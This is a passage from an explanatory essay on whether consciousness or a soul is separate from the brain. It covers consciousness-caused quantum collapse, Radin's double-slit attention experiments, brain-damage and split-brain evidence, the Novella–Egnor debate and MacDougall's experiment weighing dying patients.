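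The philosopher David Albert objected that if consciousness causes collapse, nobody can predict what matter will do without knowing exactly which things are conscious, and Wigner never specified which are. Chalmers and McQueen answer this by combining the idea with a mathematical theory of consciousness.

### A rule that would freeze the mind

They start with the physical correlate of consciousness, a set of physical states that match a subject's total experience one for one. The simplest rule is that this correlate can never be in a superposition. An electron can then be in two places at once, and so can the needle of a detector that nobody is looking at. When someone looks, the superposition spreads to her eye and through her visual system, and it collapses at the point where it would otherwise produce two experiences at once. Her brain, the detector and the electron all settle on the same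 result.

This rule fails because of the quantum Zeno effect, in which frequent measurement stops a system from changing. Under Schrödinger's equation, a system can get from one definite state to another only by passing through superpositions of the two. Take a toy brain that would go smoothly from "asleep" to "awake" in one second if left alone, and suppose it collapses to one or the other N times during that second, at equal intervals. The probability that it comes out "asleep" every time is

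[cos²(90°/N)]ᴺ

With one collapse, at the end of the second, this is zero and the sleeper wakes. With ten collapses it is 0.78, with a hundred it is 0.976, and with a thousand it is 0.998. A rule that never allows a superposition amounts to infinitely many collapses, so the sleeper never wakes up. Nor could consciousness have appeared for the first time in a universe that began without it. Chalmers and McQueen regard this objection as conclusive. (It is a rare example of a theory about consciousness that an everyday observation refutes.)

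### Gradual collapse

To fix this, they let conscious states enter superpositions but make those superpositions unstable. They borrow the mathematics from Philip Pearle, a physicist who developed a spontaneous-collapse theory. Pearle compared collapse to a game between two gamblers who start with 60 and 40 dollars and bet a dollar at a time on a fair coin until one has all the money. The gambler who starts with 60 dollars wins 60 per cent of the time. Squared amplitudes likewise drift up and down until one reaches 1, and each does so with the probability given by the Born rule.

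In the simplest version, the interference between two states fades with time t in proportion to

e^(−ωd²t/2)

where d is how much the states differ in the property that resists superposition, and ω is a constant that experimenters would have to find. Doubling the difference makes the interference fade four times as fast. Very similar experiences can therefore stay in superposition long enough for the brain to change, while very different ones separate quickly. If ω is too large, the Zeno problem returns. If it is too small, people spend long periods in superpositions of quite different experiences, and there is little reason to prefer the theory to many worlds.

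To use this equation, Chalmers and McQueen need to know which systems are conscious, what state each is in and how far apart any two states are. They chose integrated information theory (IIT), despite the objections to it, because it offers an answer to all three. They use the Q-shape, the structure that an earlier version of IIT associates with what an experience is like, because Φ, the quantity of consciousness, isn't enough by itself. If someone in a dark room looks at a screen that is in a superposition of blue and green, seeing blue and seeing green may well have the same Φ, in which case a collapse that depended on Φ would never happen.

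In *A Consciousness-Based Quantum Objective Collapse Model* (2018), Elias Okon and Miguel Ángel Sebastián made Φ the property that resists superposition. They replied to the objection about the screen by arguing that interactions with the surroundings make it extremely unlikely for two superposed experiences to have exactly the same Φ. Chalmers and McQueen answer that those interactions may not change the person's experience, and so may not change Φ. They also object that in Okon and Sebastián's model only the amount of a person's consciousness has any effect, not what she is experiencing.

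With gradual collapse, the repaired theory requires people to have superposed experiences, at least briefly. Wigner had involved consciousness in collapse because he considered such experiences absurd, and Chalmers and McQueen count them as a significant drawback of the theory. Someone with double vision can say that she sees two cups, but someone in a superposition of seeing a cup on the left and seeing it on the right would say "left" or "right", or be in a superposition of saying each. She could never report the superposed experience itself, which is the same problem that Lamme's unreported faces raise.

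### The smallest conscious machine

The theory departs from standard quantum mechanics in one testable respect. Under standard quantum mechanics, a system should keep showing interference for as long as it stays well isolated, but according to Chalmers and McQueen, interference between two different conscious states should fade even then. The simplest test case is a dyad, a pair of units that can each be 0 or 1 and that swap values at every step. Because each unit depends on the other, the pair has a small positive Φ under IIT. The states 10 and 00 have the same Φ but different Q-shapes, so a superposition of the two should be unstable.

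Building one is difficult. Any contact with the surroundings can record the state and destroy the interference, so a poorly isolated experiment would seem to confirm the theory. The feedback also has to take place inside the quantum system, because reading the values and feeding them back in would count as a measurement. In 2016 physicists built a quantum version of a gate that either swaps two values or leaves them alone, and put it in a superposition of doing both. But its signals travelled in only one direction, so Φ was apparently zero and the result doesn't test the theory. Chalmers and McQueen suggest using trapped ions, with laser pulses that exchange the states of two ions without anyone reading them.

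Even a loss of interference in a perfectly isolated dyad could have another cause, such as the collapse that Pearle thinks depends on mass. An experimenter could check this by building a second device of the same mass and materials but without the loop.

| Device with a loop | Matched device without a loop | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Interference lasts | Interference lasts | Standard quantum mechanics, or a collapse too slow to notice |
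| Interference fades | Interference fades equally fast | Outside disturbance, or a collapse that depends on mass |
| Interference fades | Interference lasts | A collapse that depends on integrated information, or on something else about the loop |

The most direct test would be to isolate a person completely, put her into a superposition of two experiences and look for interference between them. Interference would count strongly against the view that consciousness causes collapse. Its absence would support the view that humans cause collapse, though not necessarily because they are conscious. By 2019, the largest objects to have shown interference were molecules of about 2,000 atoms, and Chalmers and McQueen call the human experiment far-fetched. They think a detailed simulation of a brain on a quantum computer may be somewhat more feasible, but it wouldn't test whether collapse depends on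 the brain's biology.

Some versions have already failed. If electrons had simple experiences that differed with their position, and these differences caused rapid collapse, the double-slit experiment would produce no stripes. A fast-collapse theory is therefore hard to combine with panpsychism. Chalmers and McQueen also expect experiments to show interference in small looped systems before long, and say it would be "foolhardy" to bet against ever larger quantum computers. Supporters could respond by requiring a minimum Φ for consciousness, making collapse slower or replacing IIT. They would have to state the new threshold or rate before the next experiment.

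*Collapse and Measures of Consciousness* (2020) describes theories of this kind as testable candidates for solving the measurement problem. It also notes that people who think known science fully explains consciousness have no more reason to give it a role in fundamental physics than to give one to any other biological phenomenon. It adds that many people who do want a theory of consciousness find IIT ad hoc.

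### Two photons in a loop

McQueen has since found that the theory is harder to test than it first seemed. In *Quantum Superpositions of Conscious States in a Minimal Integrated Information Model*, McQueen, Durham and Müller (2023) describe a dyad made from two photons in optical cables that cross without touching and then feed into each other. Horizontal polarisation stands for 0 and vertical for 1. On each trip, the photons at places A and B switch positions, so the two places swap values.

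Whether this is a conscious system depends on what counts as its parts. If the parts are the photons, each keeps its polarisation and neither affects the other, so Φ is zero. If the parts are the two places, the value at A depends on the previous value at B, and Φ is positive. McQueen and colleagues choose the places, by extending a principle in IIT that favours whichever description gives more integrated information. This choice is an auxiliary assumption, so if the photons kept interfering, a defender could say that the photons were the real parts and that nothing conscious had been in the cables.

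The prediction also depends on the version of IIT. In the current version, IIT 4.0, all four states of the dyad count as a single conscious state, so a superposition of 10 and 00 is not a superposition of different experiences. A collapse theory based on IIT 4.0 therefore gives no reason to expect the interference to fade.

McQueen and colleagues also prove that a simple form of the collapse equation can't do what the theory requires. In that form, each conscious state gets one number, and the speed of collapse depends on the gap between the numbers. By a natural measure, the Q-shapes of 00 and 11 are each equally far from those of 01 and 10, so on a number line 00 and 11 must both lie halfway between 01 and 10. They therefore get the same number, even though they should be the furthest apart. Giving each state two numbers solves this problem, because the four states can then be placed at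 the corners of a square.

Chalmers and McQueen's equations use 2²ⁿ⁺¹(2ⁿ − 1) separate collapse terms for n units, or 96 for a dyad and 63,488 for five units. Having so many terms weakens the claim that this is a simple theory that small devices could test, and a law this complex deserves a low prior probability. The theory could still be true, and one can still look for fading interference without knowing every term.

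### Why a positive result would leave dualism open

Suppose experimenters found that interference faded exactly as Chalmers and McQueen's equations require. A materialist could say that an experience is identical to its physical Q-shape, and that physicists had discovered a new law about a complicated physical property. A dualist could say that the experience is distinct from the Q-shape but tied to it by a law of nature, and that the experience causes the brain's state to collapse. Both would expect the same readings from every instrument, so the likelihood ratio between their views is 1.

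Chalmers and McQueen accept this. They describe a quantum zombie world in which the physical correlates of consciousness cause collapse by themselves and everything physical happens as it does here, but nobody feels anything. They think people who already believe experience is fundamental have two reasons to prefer the dualist reading. It puts a fundamental property into a fundamental law, and it lets experience affect the physical world. These are arguments from simplicity and common sense, and a materialist who doesn't believe experience is fundamental can ignore them.

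The dualist reading is therefore unusual among accounts of mind. It denies causal closure, because a non-physical experience causes physical events, yet no experiment can distinguish it from a materialist account with the same equations.

### Paying attention to a double slit

Dean Radin, a parapsychologist at the Institute of Noetic Sciences, has looked for an effect of consciousness on interference more directly. In experiments published from 2012 onwards, he asked people to focus their attention on a double-slit apparatus and then withdraw it, while a camera recorded the pattern made by laser light. He reported that the light's intensity fell slightly when people concentrated, by about 0.001 per cent according to a later estimate, and suggested that consciousness-caused collapse might explain it. A 1977 test of whether collapse needs an observer's mind had found no such influence.

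One of Radin's funders commissioned him to repeat the work under stricter conditions. Walleczek and von Stillfried (2019) report the results in *False-Positive Effect in the Radin Double-Slit Experiment on Observer Consciousness*. Radin chose the participants and ran the sessions, but he had to fix the analysis in advance and carry it out blind, and the funder held the password to the stored protocol. There were 250 sessions with a participant and 250 sham sessions with nobody there. Each session lasted 20 minutes and contained 20 trials, for 10,000 trials in all.

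Each trial had two 30-second periods. The computer told the participant to concentrate and then relax, to relax and then concentrate, or to do the same thing in both periods. If attention dims the light, the reading should be lower in the period when the participant concentrates than in the period when they relax, and it should not differ between periods when the instruction is repeated. The sham sessions used the same sequences of instructions.

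Neither of the two predicted effects appeared with people present, but one appeared in the empty room. There, the trials labelled "concentrate, then relax" showed a drop of about 0.016 per cent (p = 0.021). Walleczek and von Stillfried conclude that the method has a hidden bias, and that Radin's earlier results may come from it.

They describe this as a false-positive rate of 50 per cent, which sounds worse than it is because there were only two tests. Even with perfect equipment, at least one of two such tests would pass their 5 per cent threshold about one time in ten. But anyone who attributes the sham result to chance should be equally willing to attribute Radin's own evidence to chance, because the combined result of his first four experiments, with 121 sessions, was only slightly stronger.

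The failure to find an effect with people present is only weak evidence against one, because this study would probably have found nothing even if the effect exists. By a measure that Walleczek and von Stillfried calculated afterwards, the average over 1,250 sham trials was uncertain by about 0.0085 per cent, more than eight times the 0.001 per cent effect that Radin claims. Detecting an effect that small reliably with equipment this noisy would take roughly 800,000 trials of each kind. For the same reason, it is hard to see how smaller experiments could have detected it unless their measurements were far less noisy.

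In a commentary with the same title, Radin, Wahbeh and colleagues (2020) replied that they had done the experiment in 2012 and 2013 and had left it unpublished at Walleczek's request. The participants also got no live feedback on their performance, which most of the original experiments had provided. The lack of feedback might explain why no effect appeared with people present, but it can't explain an effect in an empty room. *Observer Influence on Quantum Interference* (Radin, 2025) describes a newer experiment in which 47 people experienced in focusing their attention each received a custom-made optical apparatus. Because it continues Radin's own programme, it isn't an independent replication.

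None of these results counts for or against Chalmers and McQueen's theory. In their theory, consciousness collapses brain states that would otherwise produce two experiences at once, along with anything whose state has become linked to those brain states. Thinking about a distant apparatus doesn't create such a link, because it gives the participant no information about which slit the light went through. If either she or an unconscious detector did receive that information, the interference would disappear under standard quantum mechanics too. A reliable effect of attention would need another influence that their theory doesn't contain. The null result bears instead on the claim that attention itself acts at a distance like a measurement.

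### Dice and decisions

Many dualists want a person's decision to determine what her body does, which requires more than a mind that makes outcomes definite. Cucu (2020), in *Does Consciousness-Collapse Quantum Mechanics Facilitate Dualistic Mental Causation?*, argues that collapse can't provide this if it obeys the Born rule. Suppose a brain is in a superposition of four states with equal amplitudes, and only one of them leads to a raised arm. Over many such occasions, the arm will go up a quarter of the time, however often the person wants to raise it.

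The intended movement becomes more likely if many different brain states produce it. But someone who tried to raise her arm would still sometimes stamp her foot, and people don't make that kind of error. One could reply that earlier, ordinary brain processes have already given nearly all the amplitude to states that raise the arm. That would make her movements reliable, but those processes would explain the reliability, and the collapse would add only a final random selection.

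Chalmers and McQueen agree with most of this. They concede that consciousness makes intelligent behaviour no more likely than it would be if some other property caused the collapse. The same is true of saying "I am conscious", so the theory doesn't escape the paradox of phenomenal judgment. They reply that consciousness is still the actual cause, and that it isn't clear why its role must be one that nothing else could have played.

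The physicist Henry Stapp tried to give the mind more control without changing the probabilities. In his theory, the mind asks the brain yes-or-no questions, such as "Am I moving my finger?", and each question causes a collapse. When the answer is yes, the mind keeps asking, and the Zeno effect holds the brain in that state until the finger moves. The philosopher David Bourget calculated how often this would fail. If each attempt has at best an even chance of success, and there is time for between two and five attempts, the person fails to move her finger between 25 and 3 per cent of the time. Stapp replied that the attempts could be less than a millisecond apart, which would allow many more of them. But the Zeno effect also holds the brain in a "no" state, so asking again too soon after a "no" mostly produces another "no", unless the brain state changes just as quickly.

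A dualist could instead give up the Born rule inside brains, as Cucu and Pitts gave up the conservation of energy there. Chalmers and McQueen mention a version in which the experience of choosing makes more intelligent actions more likely, though they don't find it attractive. This version could at least be tested. If the Born rule gave each of two actions a 50 per cent chance, and the experience of choosing raised the chance of the more intelligent one to 60 per cent, then over about 225 such decisions the difference would be three times the standard deviation expected by chance. But nobody can work out the amplitudes for a living brain, so it would be hard to know that the odds were even to begin with.

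## Brain injury and split brains as tests of the soul

Doctors can see how people's minds change when disease, injury or surgery destroys part of the brain. Many people who believe in a soul think that it is what remembers, reasons and chooses. If brain damage can change memory, reasoning and choice, such a soul seems to have no function left. This is called the argument from dependence, or the argument from brain damage.

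### Losing memory and restraint

In 1953 a surgeon treated Henry Molaison's epilepsy by removing much of the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, from both sides. Molaison, who was 27, could still hold a conversation and do well on intelligence tests, but he formed almost no lasting memories of new events for the remaining 55 years of his life. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace a star while he watched his hand in a mirror. He improved over three days of practice, though he never remembered having done it before.

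In 2003 the neurologists Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow described a 40-year-old teacher who had begun collecting child pornography and making advances to his young stepdaughter. He knew this was wrong but didn't stop. Doctors found a large tumour at the front of his brain, and the urges went away after surgeons removed it. When he later started collecting pornography again, a scan showed that the tumour had grown back.

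Drugs can also change people's moods. The Conversation gives the example of tetrabenazine, which depletes dopamine, noradrenaline and serotonin in the brain and makes some people depressed.

These cases count heavily against a soul that stores memories or forms desires without the brain's help, because the surgeon removed only brain tissue from Molaison. Epiphenomenalists can accept these cases, as they can Whittenberger's evidence. In *The Argument from Brain Damage Vindicated* (2015), Fishman and the philosopher Rocco Gennaro also think it reasonable to conclude that all experience ends when all brain activity does, because damage to part of the brain can abolish particular kinds of experience.

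### The brain as the soul's instrument

Dualists usually reply that the brain is an instrument the soul uses, and that a good pianist sounds bad on a broken piano without having lost any skill. William James gave the best-known version of this reply in his 1898 lecture *Human Immortality*. He granted that thought is a function of the brain, but pointed out that a function can be to transmit something rather than produce it. A kettle produces steam, whereas coloured glass only transmits light from elsewhere. If the brain transmits thought in the same way, thought could continue after the brain had gone.

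The cognitive scientist Julien Musolino asked how souls that need functioning brains could function without them. In *The Astonishing Hypothesis*, Menuge (2015) similarly replies that brain damage shows only that the soul needs a brain to connect with the body and the outside world.

If brain damage breaks only the soul's connection to the body, patients should go on thinking as before and be frustrated that they can't express their thoughts. This does happen in locked-in syndrome, where people think clearly but can move little besides their eyes. But the teacher's desires changed, not only his ability to express them. After a stroke in the right hemisphere, some people ignore everything on their left, and *Illuminating consciousness* notes that they often don't know anything is wrong. An intact soul should notice such a loss, as a pianist would notice that half the keys were missing.

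Coloured glass is a better comparison for these cases, because the glass changes the light that gets through. But the comparison would fit almost any other pattern of damage equally well. James wanted to show that immortality was compatible with whatever physiologists found, and by 1898 they had known for decades that damage to certain areas takes away speech. His theory gave no reason to expect that Molaison would stop forming new memories but still learn new skills.

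Materialism didn't predict that either, and the surgeon probably wouldn't have operated if he had foreseen it. Materialists could predict only that damage should take away abilities like memory and judgement, as well as the means of expressing them.

Suppose a dualist initially thought three versions of dualism equally likely: that brain damage affects only movement and the senses, that it also affects memory, or that it can affect every part of the mind. Only the third fits the evidence, so the odds of dualism against materialism fall to a third of their earlier value. This reduction is modest and happens only once, because a dualist who now holds the third view expects the next case like Molaison's as confidently as a materialist does.

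### What Novella and Egnor predicted

In 2008 the neurologist Steven Novella and the neurosurgeon Michael Egnor, who defends intelligent design, argued on their blogs about whose view of the mind had predicted the evidence. In *The Mind-Brain Problem* (2008), Novella wrote that every prediction of the view that the brain causes the mind had come true. He then listed five predictions in *Intelligent Design of the Brain* (2008) and challenged Egnor to name one that had failed. Egnor answered with five of his own, which Novella quotes in *Dr. Egnor Won't Give Up* (2008).

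| | Novella: the brain produces the whole mind | Egnor: something else contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Mental activity without brain function | Never happens | Sometimes happens |
| A change in brain function | Changes the mind | Doesn't necessarily change the mind |
| Brain damage | Damages mental function | Doesn't necessarily damage it |
| Brain development | Goes with mental development | Doesn't necessarily go with it |
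| Correlation between brain activity and mental activity | Researchers will find it, however they look | Researchers won't always find it |

Egnor's claim that brain injury does "not necessarily" impair the mind rules nothing out. Even if every injury did impair it, he could still say that the impairment wasn't necessary. Novella's predictions are riskier, but some are too strong if taken literally, since materialists don't expect every small change in the brain to have a noticeable effect.

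Egnor (2011) writes that for 20 years he had performed an operation for hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain, that involves making holes in the frontal lobe and the hypothalamus. He had never met a patient with a discernible deficit from it, though Novella cited a study that found lasting problems with memory and planning. Egnor says that changes in the brain sometimes but not always change the mind, and calls this a basic prediction of Thomistic dualism, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas. Materialists predict it too, so it doesn't favour either side.

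Mental activity without brain function would support Egnor's view. He cited a 23-year-old woman whom doctors had diagnosed as vegetative, meaning awake but unaware. When Adrian Owen and his colleagues asked her to imagine playing tennis or walking through her home, a scanner showed the same patterns of brain activity as in healthy people. Egnor argued that standard brain tests had found no mind and the scanner had found a normal one. But the scanner measured blood flow in her brain, so it revealed more brain function than her doctors had known about, which is the opposite of what Egnor needed. Novella compares the scanner to a large telescope that picks up objects smaller ones had missed.

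They also disagreed about a study in which people chose between two buttons while lying in a scanner. Novella (2008), in *More Sloppy Thinking from Michael Egnor on Neuroscience*, reports that activity in two brain regions predicted the choice 7 to 10 seconds ahead with about 60 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Egnor thought it implausible that experimental error could explain all the wrong predictions. Novella replied that even activity in the motor cortex, which controls the hand that presses the button, correctly identified the choice only 75 per cent of the time. Dualists and materialists agree that the motor cortex moves the hand, so the errors there give some idea of how imprecise the method is.

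Egnor did predict in this exchange that the correlation between mind and brain would stay below 100 per cent even after allowing for error. To test this prediction, he would have to say how much error to allow.

Novella was less careful about which theory he was attacking. In January he said that dualists had retreated to a version of dualism that nobody could falsify. In February he said that dualism predicts mental function separate from brain function, and that there was no evidence of any. The January complaint is fair when applied to James's theory about living people. The February complaint is fair when applied to the theory that a soul can think while the brain is inactive, but evidence against that theory doesn't refute James's.

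### Penfield's electrodes

In *The Immortal Mind* (2025), Egnor and the journalist Denyse O'Leary argue that neuroscience supports belief in an immortal soul. Much of their case comes from Wilder Penfield, a neurosurgeon who treated epilepsy in Montreal. Heeger explains in *Perception Lecture Notes* that surgeons sometimes keep such patients awake under local anaesthetic and stimulate the brain with an electric current to avoid removing an area that language depends on.

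According to Mind Matters' *Michael Egnor at The Stream* (2025), Penfield stimulated the brains of 1,100 patients hundreds of thousands of times over 40 years. He produced movements, perceptions, memories and emotions, but never abstract thought. Egnor says that seizures don't produce it either, and that no one has ever had a seizure that made them do arithmetic. Penfield began as a materialist and ended as a dualist, and published his later views in *The Mystery of the Mind* (Penfield, 1975).

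Discover's *We Really Are Sorry, But Your Soul is Still Dead* replies that hammering one piano key never produces a Mozart concerto, but this doesn't show that pianists are magic. An electrode similarly excites only a few million cells in a network of about 100 billion. The article describes a study in which people privately decided whether to add or subtract two numbers. Researchers could imperfectly predict the decision from the pattern of activity across part of the prefrontal cortex, but no single point in that area was linked to either choice.

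In Mind Matters' *Why Egnor Finds Neuroscientists' Lack of Curiosity "Unbelievable"* (2026), Egnor argues that complexity alone can't explain why brain stimulation evokes memories but not abstract thoughts. A five-year-old can think that one plus one is two, whereas a single stimulation has brought back a detailed conversation from decades earlier. A materialist can reply that a memory is a stored pattern that a crude stimulus might set off, while reasoning takes several steps in the right order. That doesn't explain why stimulation never makes a patient think "one plus one is two". But if it did, Egnor could call the thought a memory of a school lesson, and it isn't clear what he would accept as an abstract thought.

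There may also be counterexamples. Egnor (2019) describes an exchange with Faizal Ali, a psychiatrist who pointed to "forced thinking" seizures, in which thoughts intrude on the patient. Egnor also says that Penfield never evoked free will. In 2009, however, Michel Desmurget and his colleagues stimulated the parietal cortex of patients awake during surgery, and they said they wanted to move a hand or their lips. With a stronger current, the patients believed they had moved when they hadn't. Egnor could reply that an urge isn't a choice.

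Surgeons can also stop people from doing arithmetic by stimulating certain spots in the left parietal lobe. This is hard to explain if abstract thought doesn't come from the brain, unless the soul needs the brain to do arithmetic. But if it does, Penfield's failure to evoke abstract thought no longer shows that the soul produces such thought alone.

One of Egnor's own cases raises a similar problem. The College Fix's *former atheist neurosurgeon gives case for existence of the soul* reports that he talked for hours with a woman while removing part of her left frontal lobe, which he says his textbooks implied was impossible. But he had kept her awake to protect her speech centre, which only makes sense if cutting in the wrong place could have taken away her speech.

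### Cutting the bridge between the hemispheres

Many dualists make the more definite claim that a soul can't be divided. Descartes argued that the mind must differ from the body because only the body has parts. O'Leary (2025) calls the soul "an indivisible immaterial unity".

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two hemispheres. The left hemisphere usually controls speech and the right hand, and receives what a person sees to the right of the point she is looking at. The right hemisphere controls the left hand and receives what she sees on the left.

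In the 1960s Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga tested people who had undergone split-brain surgery. When a picture appeared on the left, patients often said they had seen nothing, yet could pick out the matching object with their left hand. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) describes a patient called Joe who drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after the word "Texas" appeared on his left, but had no idea why. Sperry believed that each hemisphere had its own consciousness, and an article in The Conversation concludes that Descartes was wrong to think the soul was indivisible.

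This does rule out one kind of soul. If an undivided soul received everything from both hemispheres and controlled both hands and the mouth, Joe should have been able to say "Texas". Eccles avoided the problem by connecting the self to the speaking hemisphere, which implies that the right hemisphere drew the hat without experiencing anything. Another dualist could say that Joe's single soul saw the word but couldn't pass it to the part of the brain that controls speech. Someone who thinks that brains generate souls could say that the surgery created a second one. The experiments can't easily distinguish these views, because the right hemisphere can't describe what it is like to see the word, if it is like anything.

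Split-brain patients mostly behave normally in daily life and say they feel unchanged. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* adds that they don't report a second personality. This is weak evidence that they have only one mind, since the answers come from the hemisphere that can speak.

### One perceiver or two?

In 2017 Yair Pinto and his colleagues challenged the classic account with tests of two patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut. The patients reported whether something had appeared, where it was, and what it was or which way it pointed. They answered with the left hand, the right hand or speech, and rated their confidence. They did well above chance across the whole visual field, whichever way they answered. One patient was better at matching pictures that appeared on the left and at naming those that appeared on the right, but again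 the hand he used made no difference. Pinto's team concluded that the surgery had divided perception without creating two conscious perceivers.

Someone who believes in an indivisible soul might hope for that, but there are other explanations. Deeper connections between the hemispheres survive the surgery. Each hemisphere also has some control over the arm on its own side. And in what Gazzaniga and Lukas Volz call cross-cueing, one hemisphere may pick up cues from the other, such as a small eye movement. In the 2020 review, Pinto, Volz and their colleagues say there isn't enough evidence to decide whether these patients have one consciousness or two.

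Materialists also disagree about how many conscious subjects a split-brain patient has. De Haan and colleagues think that integrated information theory and global workspace theory both imply two, while Lamme's theory allows for one subject whose experiences are poorly connected. Evidence of a single subject would therefore count against the first two theories without favouring a soul over Lamme's theory.

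The review suggests having a patient choose one of four options by imagining something different for each, while a scanner reads the choice from each hemisphere separately. Two independent minds choosing at random would agree in about 5 of 20 trials. If the hemispheres agreed in all 20, there might be only one chooser, or the answer might have travelled between them through the deeper connections.

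Some philosophers, including Nagel, have suggested that a split-brain patient may have something between one mind and two. Indivisible souls can't come in fractions, so evidence of this would be a more serious problem for dualists than evidence of two minds. So far nobody knows how to measure whether a patient has an in-between number of minds.

### The patient with one centimetre left

In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) tested three people with a completely cut corpus callosum and a man, BT, whose surgeon had left about a centimetre of it intact at the back. In one test, the experimenter touched a blindfolded patient's finger, and the patient had to show the same place on that hand or the matching place on the other. Guessing would be right 20 to 25 per cent of the time.

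| Patient | Corpus callosum | Correct on the same hand | Correct on the other hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| BT | About 1 cm left | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| NR | Completely cut | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| TJ | Completely cut | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 |
| LJ | Completely cut | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 |

When the experimenters put an object in TJ's left hand, she said she felt nothing, although she could accurately locate touches on that hand with her left thumb. She couldn't arrange coloured blocks into a simple square with her right hand, and said there was something wrong with her vision. Her left hand then made most of the patterns quickly.

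Bekir and colleagues found no sign of the unified control that Pinto reported, and suggest that cross-cueing may explain his results. TJ's scores are convincing, but some of the other patients' scores come from very few trials. NR named three of five objects placed in his left hand, which the researchers count as no better than chance, and he made the block patterns equally well with both hands. They use "unity" to mean that information passes between the hemispheres and can guide the hands and speech. A patient could lack this and still have a single consciousness, so the study doesn't settle how many conscious subjects TJ is.

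The researchers had expected BT's remaining fibres to carry only visual information, but he showed no disconnection in any test. They tested him about six years after surgery, and his brain may have reorganised itself in that time.

The importance of a mere centimetre of fibres is awkward for a dualist who thinks the soul unites experiences. She can say that the soul needs the fibres to bring experiences together, but then the fibres explain why BT can name what is in his left hand and TJ can't, and the soul adds nothing to the explanation.

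*Hemispheric disparity theory*, a 2026 paper, argues that the unity of the conscious mind is only apparent, even in people with intact brains. If so, dualists can't use that unity as evidence for a soul. But this is a new interpretation of split-brain findings, and other interpretations also fit them.

### Lowe's dualism as a testable theory

The philosopher E. J. Lowe held that a person is distinct from her body and has no parts, but has a shape and location because her body does. Jones and LaRock (2021), in *From Murphy's Christian Physicalism to Lowe's Dualism*, try to turn this into a testable theory. They point out that separate circuits process colour and shape, and that nobody has found a single place in the brain where all this information comes together. But the brain's electromagnetic field is continuous, so they suggest that it generates a subject who unites the experiences of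 colour and shape and acts back on the neurons.

They predict that each kind of sensation will accompany electrical activity in particular proteins, such as TRPM8 for cold and TRPV1 for heat. They also cite a 2019 experiment in which activity in a piece of hippocampus spread across a cut that had severed its synapses, apparently through the electric field. They see this as a major step towards carrying out Libet's test on human patients.

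These tests can show whether electric fields matter to experience, but they can't test dualism, because a materialist who thinks that experience is an electromagnetic field would make the same predictions. Split-brain patients already provide a rough version of the test in people. Whatever field crossed the gap in TJ's brain didn't let her say what was in her left hand. Jones and LaRock could answer that the fields they have in mind are strong only close to active circuits.

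They do claim that subjects often depart from the causal laws of physical science, which materialists would reject. One of their suggestions is that each subject is a new kind of energy field that acts on electromagnetic fields at short distances. This is open to Carroll's objection that physicists would already have found any field strong enough to affect neurons. Like Beck and Eccles, they don't say how large the effect would be.

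### Moreland on why neuroscience is beside the point

Moreland (2023) argues in *On the alleged explanatory impotence/conceptual vacuity of substance dualism* that critics are looking for the wrong kind of evidence. Many dualists believe in the soul because they seem to be directly aware of it, or because of philosophical arguments such as the one from the unity of consciousness. They never proposed it to explain brain scans, so he considers discoveries about how the mind depends on the brain "simply beside the point".

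Moreland gives the example of mirror neurons, and asks us to assume that people who lose them can't feel empathy. Materialists, substance dualists and people who believe in non-physical properties but not in souls can all expect this. They disagree only about what the feeling is and whether a brain or a soul has it. Moreland notes that Eccles, Sperry and Francis Crick knew the same neuroscience but held three different views of the mind.

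He is right about the soul he describes, but that soul is compatible with the evidence because he lets it depend on the brain for everything that doctors have seen damage take away. The effects of Molaison's surgery, or of a current applied to the parietal lobe, can count against the claim that the soul remembers or reasons without the brain.

Moreland goes further and says that failures to predict empirical data count for little against dualism, however many there are, because a theory's nature should determine which kinds of evidence matter most. This would let supporters of any theory discount the evidence they like least. Yet in his own example from chemistry, he agrees that enough exceptions of different kinds would have justified giving up a rule about how certain molecules react. Chemists kept that rule despite an exception that nobody could explain from 1869 to 1933.

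Moreland also claims an empirical success for dualism. In 2011 Jeffrey Schwartz and Rebecca Gladding published a treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder, which he says they based on the idea of a soul with free will. When patients felt an urge to wash their hands, they were to pause and deliberately think about something else. After some weeks, brain scans showed improvement in the affected regions. Materialists also expect practice to change the brain, because they think deliberate thinking is itself brain activity.

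## Looking for a soul at death: weighing the dying and hidden targets

A dualist can say that brain damage does not harm the soul, only its ability to work through the brain. The soul supposedly leaves the brain at death, and a few researchers have tried to detect it leaving.

### MacDougall's scale

Duncan MacDougall, a doctor in Haverhill, Massachusetts, thought that a departing soul should have weight. In *Hypothesis Concerning Soul Substance Together with Experimental Evidence*, MacDougall (1907) argued that a personality that survives death must take up space, so it must consist either of matter with weight or of something like the ether, the weightless medium that physicists then believed filled all space. He thought the ether was too continuous to form separate persons. To test for a soul with weight, he put a bed on a platform scale sensitive to a fifth of an ounce, or about 6 grams,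 and weighed six patients as they died.

| Patient | Loss of weight | MacDougall's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1, tuberculosis | 21 g within seconds of death | Counted |
| 2, tuberculosis | 14 g at the last twitch of his face, 46 g by the time the doctors were sure he was dead | Counted |
| 3, tuberculosis | 14 g at death, 28 g more a few minutes later | Counted |
| 4, diabetic coma | 11 to 14 g | Discarded, because the scale was poorly adjusted and opponents of the work interfered |
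| 5, tuberculosis | 11 g at death | Counted |
| 6 | 43 g, perhaps from a weight that slipped | Discarded, because the patient died while he was still adjusting the beam |

The famous "21 grams" comes from the first patient, who lost three-quarters of an ounce. No other patient gave the same figure. MacDougall also tested fifteen dogs, on scales sensitive to about 2 grams, and found no loss at death. Snopes points out that this result suited his religious belief that animals have no souls. But he had drugged the dogs to keep them still, and he admitted that the drugs spoiled the tests.

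Another doctor, Augustus Clarke, objected in 1907 that the body warms up when the lungs stop cooling the blood, and that the extra sweat could account for the missing weight. Dogs hardly sweat, so they would lose nothing. MacDougall replied, according to Discover, that circulation stops at death, so the heat wouldn't reach the skin. MacDougall had the stronger argument, because his first patient had been losing an ounce an hour through breath and sweat, and losing three-quarters of an ounce in five seconds would have required water loss more than 500 times as fast.

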